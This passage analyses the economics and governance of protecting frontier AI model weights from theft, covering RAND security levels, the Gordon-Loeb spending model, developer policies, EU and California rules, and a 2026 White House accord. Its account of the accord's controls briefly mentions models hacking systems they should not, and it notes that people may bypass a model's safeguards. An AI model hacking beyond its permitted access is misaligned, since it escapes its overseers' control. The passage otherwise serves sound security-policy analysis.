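A leading laboratory needs SL4 for its released models if they are worth $1 billion to a state. It may also have an internal model that speeds up AI research. If a state values that model at $10 billion, even a $1 billion operation breaks even at a 10 per cent chance of success, so the model needs SL5. The internal model has fewer copies to guard, which makes SL5 more affordable, but researchers' need for direct access raises the cost.

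The mid-sized developer's $50 million model is just above the threshold for SL4. If free models catch up after six months and the model's value falls in a straight line until then, it will be worth less than $40 million about five weeks after release. SL3 with few accounts is probably enough for the models this developer sells, but the next model probably needs something closer to SL4.

In the earlier example, the small company's specialised biology model has weights worth $0.5 million to a criminal crew and $20 million to a state, so under the rule it needs SL3. But SL3 looks too low if the model could help someone make a new biological weapon. If the company can't afford a higher level, it should consider keeping the weights in somebody else's secure facility or not training the model at all.

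### Private loss and public harm

The rule is based only on what thieves gain. A developer's budget usually depends on what the developer would lose, and neither amount includes the harm a theft does to everyone else.

The standard model of how much a company should spend comes from the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Let v be the chance of a breach without extra spending, L the company's loss from a breach, z the extra spending, and S(z, v) the chance of a breach after spending it. (This S has nothing to do with the penalty in the attacker's formula.) The company's expected net benefit is:

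[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before. The company should therefore stop spending when another dollar would save one dollar of expected loss. They tried two families of curves, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how well spending works. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeds vL/e, or about 37 per cent of the expected loss.

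The 37 per cent is a maximum, and the best amount is often much lower. That maximum also depends on the curves used, since later researchers found other curves that fit the same general assumptions and justify spending more. The model covers a single period and a company that is indifferent to risk. It fits the theft of a dangerous AI model badly, because its attackers don't react to the defences and Gordon and Loeb set catastrophic losses aside. It still shows what happens when a company counts only its own loss.

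Suppose a theft would cost a developer $500 million and has a 20 per cent chance of happening each year. The expected annual loss is $100 million, and the ceiling on security spending is about $37 million. On the first curve, with β = 1 and α = 0.04 per million dollars, the optimal spending is $25 million, which halves the chance of theft to 10 per cent.

If a theft would also do $4 billion of harm to other people, the best spending for society rises to $125 million, which cuts the chance of theft to 3.3 per cent. But a developer that spent this much would be about $42 million worse off than if it had spent nothing, so companies seem unlikely to do it voluntarily.

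Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* points out that a foreign government could plant a hidden weakness in an AI system to use in wartime without affecting the company's peacetime profits. Theft may also do the company no direct financial or reputational harm if the public never learns of the hack, as Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*.

The biology company also shows that a model can sell for little and still be dangerous. A terrorist group might be able to pay only $100,000 for it. If the group could then do $10 billion of harm, a 5 per cent yearly chance of theft means an expected harm of $500 million a year. A developer should therefore work out one security level from what attackers would gain and another from the harm they could do, and adopt the higher one. Where the estimates are close, rounding up makes sense because a company can relax excessive security but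 can't get stolen weights back.

### Levels triggered by capability

AI companies' own policies mostly base security levels on how dangerous a model is. The companies test their models and promise stronger protection once a model can do certain harmful things. This has a practical advantage over the rule, since a developer can test its own model but has to guess how much it is worth to a foreign agency.

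Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, says the most about attackers. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". In the second case, the relevant attackers are teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities.

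It again recommends roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It says developers of such models should also make a strong argument that theft won't help even teams backed by top-tier states cause a catastrophe, and should protect against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. SL4 seems too low for this, because RAND expects it to stop most standard operations, and top-tier states can also mount top-priority ones.

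These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't. It plans to maintain or improve its current protections and to research much stronger ones. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the older policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with such a model and can't make a strong case that it has contained the risk.

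The policy also shows why Anthropic decided in May 2025 that its current standard did not need to stop sophisticated insiders. The company was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model for weapons, and thought they were more likely to get one by bypassing its safeguards than by stealing the weights. This is a sensible argument about accessibility, since few people will steal a model if they can bypass its safeguards. But it gives too little weight to leaks, because a single employee could give everyone the weights by posting them online, as people with copies did with LLaMA and Miqu.

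Nevo criticised two other companies' frameworks in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties, which would leave those models open to theft by criminal gangs and insiders. According to Nevo, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. The general audit standards that OpenAI has since cited are more concrete but don't correspond to a particular class of attacker.

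Capability triggers, too, can miss a model that is very good at ordinary office work, even though it might be worth a lot to a rival company. Its theft would mostly hurt the developer and its shareholders, so a government might reasonably leave its security to them.

### What laws and the White House Accord require

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Stelling and colleagues explain that providers can show compliance by signing its Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria. Each signatory must state which attackers it means to stop, and these must include outsiders without state backing, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The Code exempts a model from these security duties if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which follows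 the same reasoning about value as attacker economics.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders or outsiders, but it doesn't set a security level. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A fine of that size wouldn't persuade the developer in the earlier example to spend another $100 million. The duty to publish a framework applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it wouldn't cover the small biology company.

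In September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls concern what models can do, including whether they hack systems they shouldn't. Neither that article nor *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions weight theft.

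| Framework or rule | What it asks for on weight security | Attackers it names |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Current protections or better; about SL4 as an industry-wide recommendation | Small teams, well-funded groups, top-tier states, insiders |
| Google DeepMind's framework, as of 2025 | SL2 for models that help cause mass casualties | Only those implied by SL2 |
| OpenAI's framework, as of 2025 | Safeguards that depend on capability, with no RAND level | No class of attacker |
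| EU Code of Practice | A security goal and measures to meet it | The company must name them, including insiders and non-state outsiders |
| California's SB 53 | A published account of how the company secures unreleased weights | "Internal or external parties" |
| White House Accord | Nothing specific, in Mascellino's account | None |

The Accord could still improve weight security. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. If those standards require each company to name the attackers it can stop, auditors will have a specific claim to test. Otherwise, two auditors could approve very different levels of protection.

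### Is SL5 attainable, and is it worth the cost?

Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He also cited RAND's estimate that the research might take five years. He thought commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but no further.

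Under Gordon and Loeb's ceiling, spending a third of a $10 billion budget, or $3.3 billion, makes sense only if the expected yearly loss is at least $9 billion. Few companies could justify this from their own losses, but a government might if it were worried about weapons or a rival's military.

Ladish's time estimate, from his February 2024 talk, now looks too pessimistic for facilities that only run models, because RAND's 2026 design for such facilities uses existing technology. Research is harder to protect because people have to train models, alter them and look inside them. Waiting for approvals and working with restricted tools could slow research a good deal, including safety research. If a laboratory with a four-month lead slowed its research by a quarter while its rivals continued at full speed, it would lose the lead in 16 months.

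Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, accepts that companies can't afford to protect everything against the best attackers. He thinks they should concentrate on weights, because the files are huge and almost nobody needs to handle them directly. Algorithmic ideas are much harder to protect, since an employee can memorize them. He cites the private keys behind secure internet connections, some of which would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, as evidence that something in constant use can be strongly protected.

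The comparison with keys is encouraging, but weights are harder to protect. A key is tiny and can stay inside one special device, while a popular model has to run on thousands of servers. Brundage himself wrote that secure hardware for models didn't yet work at production scale. His narrower aim of making weights much more expensive to steal than to recreate still seems right. A company or state that can build its own model would then have little reason to steal one.

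Full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, so Nevo proposes developing the tools now and deciding later where to use them. He suggests a government-led programme lasting two to three years, starting with small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. This approach is attractive because a model's value can rise faster than anyone can build a secure data centre, and because it would be wasteful to put every chatbot in one.

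Security below SL5 is still worthwhile. A developer at SL4 may lose its weights to a top-priority state operation, but it keeps them from criminals and most spies. A state that steals a dangerous model will probably guard its copy too, if only to keep it from rivals, so the theft is likely to do less harm than if a gang or an activist had put the weights online.

### Could better security speed up the race?

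*Hot Take*, a short forum post, argues that stronger security could make things worse. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so few would pay to do it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build a very powerful AI might dominate all the others. Each would then have a strong reason to race, both to win and to avoid losing to a rival whose model it couldn't copy.

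The post includes evidence against its own argument. According to the post, state hackers could almost certainly steal the leading models, yet investors had just put $40 billion into OpenAI.

This is probably because a secret theft by a state does little damage to a developer's sales. An intelligence agency running a few hundred copies of a stolen model doesn't take OpenAI's customers, and a thief who sold access publicly would have trouble competing. Investors therefore have little reason to avoid a developer with poor security or to invest more when its security improves.

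Governments differ because a military advantage is worth more if it lasts, so strong security might make them more willing to fund a race. It might also let the leader slow down, because a leader whose models leak immediately can stay ahead only by continuing to race. It isn't clear which effect is larger, and rivals could follow through distillation and published research in either case. The post also concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse. The racing argument seems too uncertain to justify leaving a dangerous model easy to steal.

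### Do hardened leaders expose weaker firms?

If the leading laboratories improve their defences, some attackers may instead target companies that haven't. States are probably more likely to do this than ordinary thieves.

Suppose five laboratories have similar models and a state tries to steal from all of them. Its chance of success is 1 per cent at four of them and 20 per cent at the fifth, so its chance of getting at least one model is 23 per cent. If the four strong laboratories cut their risk to 0.1 per cent, that chance falls only to 20 per cent. If the weak laboratory cuts its risk to 1 per cent instead, it falls to 5 per cent.

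A government that wants to keep the capability from a rival has to consider this calculation, though a company that only wants to keep its own weights can ignore it. The government gets far more from improving security at the weakest laboratory than from perfecting it at the strongest. The leaders still have good reason not to delay their own improvements, because their weights are usually the most valuable and the methods they develop can make security cheaper for everyone else.

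### Who should pay for the guards?

Companies that underinvest in security because the harm falls on others need either rules or help. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compares four options for AI.

They judged compulsory government standards the most likely to protect against states, because the standards would cover every developer of high-risk models and carry legal penalties. These standards would also cost the industry the most. Making good security a condition of federal contracts would be milder but would miss companies that don't sell to the government. An industry certificate would probably have easier requirements, since companies could refuse to join. Voluntary cooperation would impose no burden but would leave security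 uneven, which is a serious weakness if attackers can choose among several laboratories.

Government can also provide guardianship that companies cannot. *AI Security Priorities* proposes that the United States decide in advance how it would respond to the theft of weights, for instance with sanctions, and tell other governments enough about the plan to deter them. This would raise the attacker's expected penalty, which developers can hardly affect. But announcing that certain models are strategic assets would also show attackers which ones to steal. Sharing secret intelligence about attackers with developers and helping them vet staff look like safer first steps.

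The main objections are that strict rules could slow innovation and shut out small firms, and that officials might use security to justify wider control. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market with export controls in June 2026, then worked with the company on their security before allowing them back. The government has since discussed a framework with developers but has not made it public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that people can see and question what it does.

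Secrecy is reasonable for details that would help a thief, such as where the alarms are. It is harder to defend for the rule that determines which security level each company needs, because companies must know the rule to plan their spending.

The case for public help is strongest for the small biology company, because it has the least money and almost all the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Nevo suggests that the pilot facilities could also accept models that are found only after training to need strong protection. A company in this position could keep its customers while a publicly funded facility guarded the weights.
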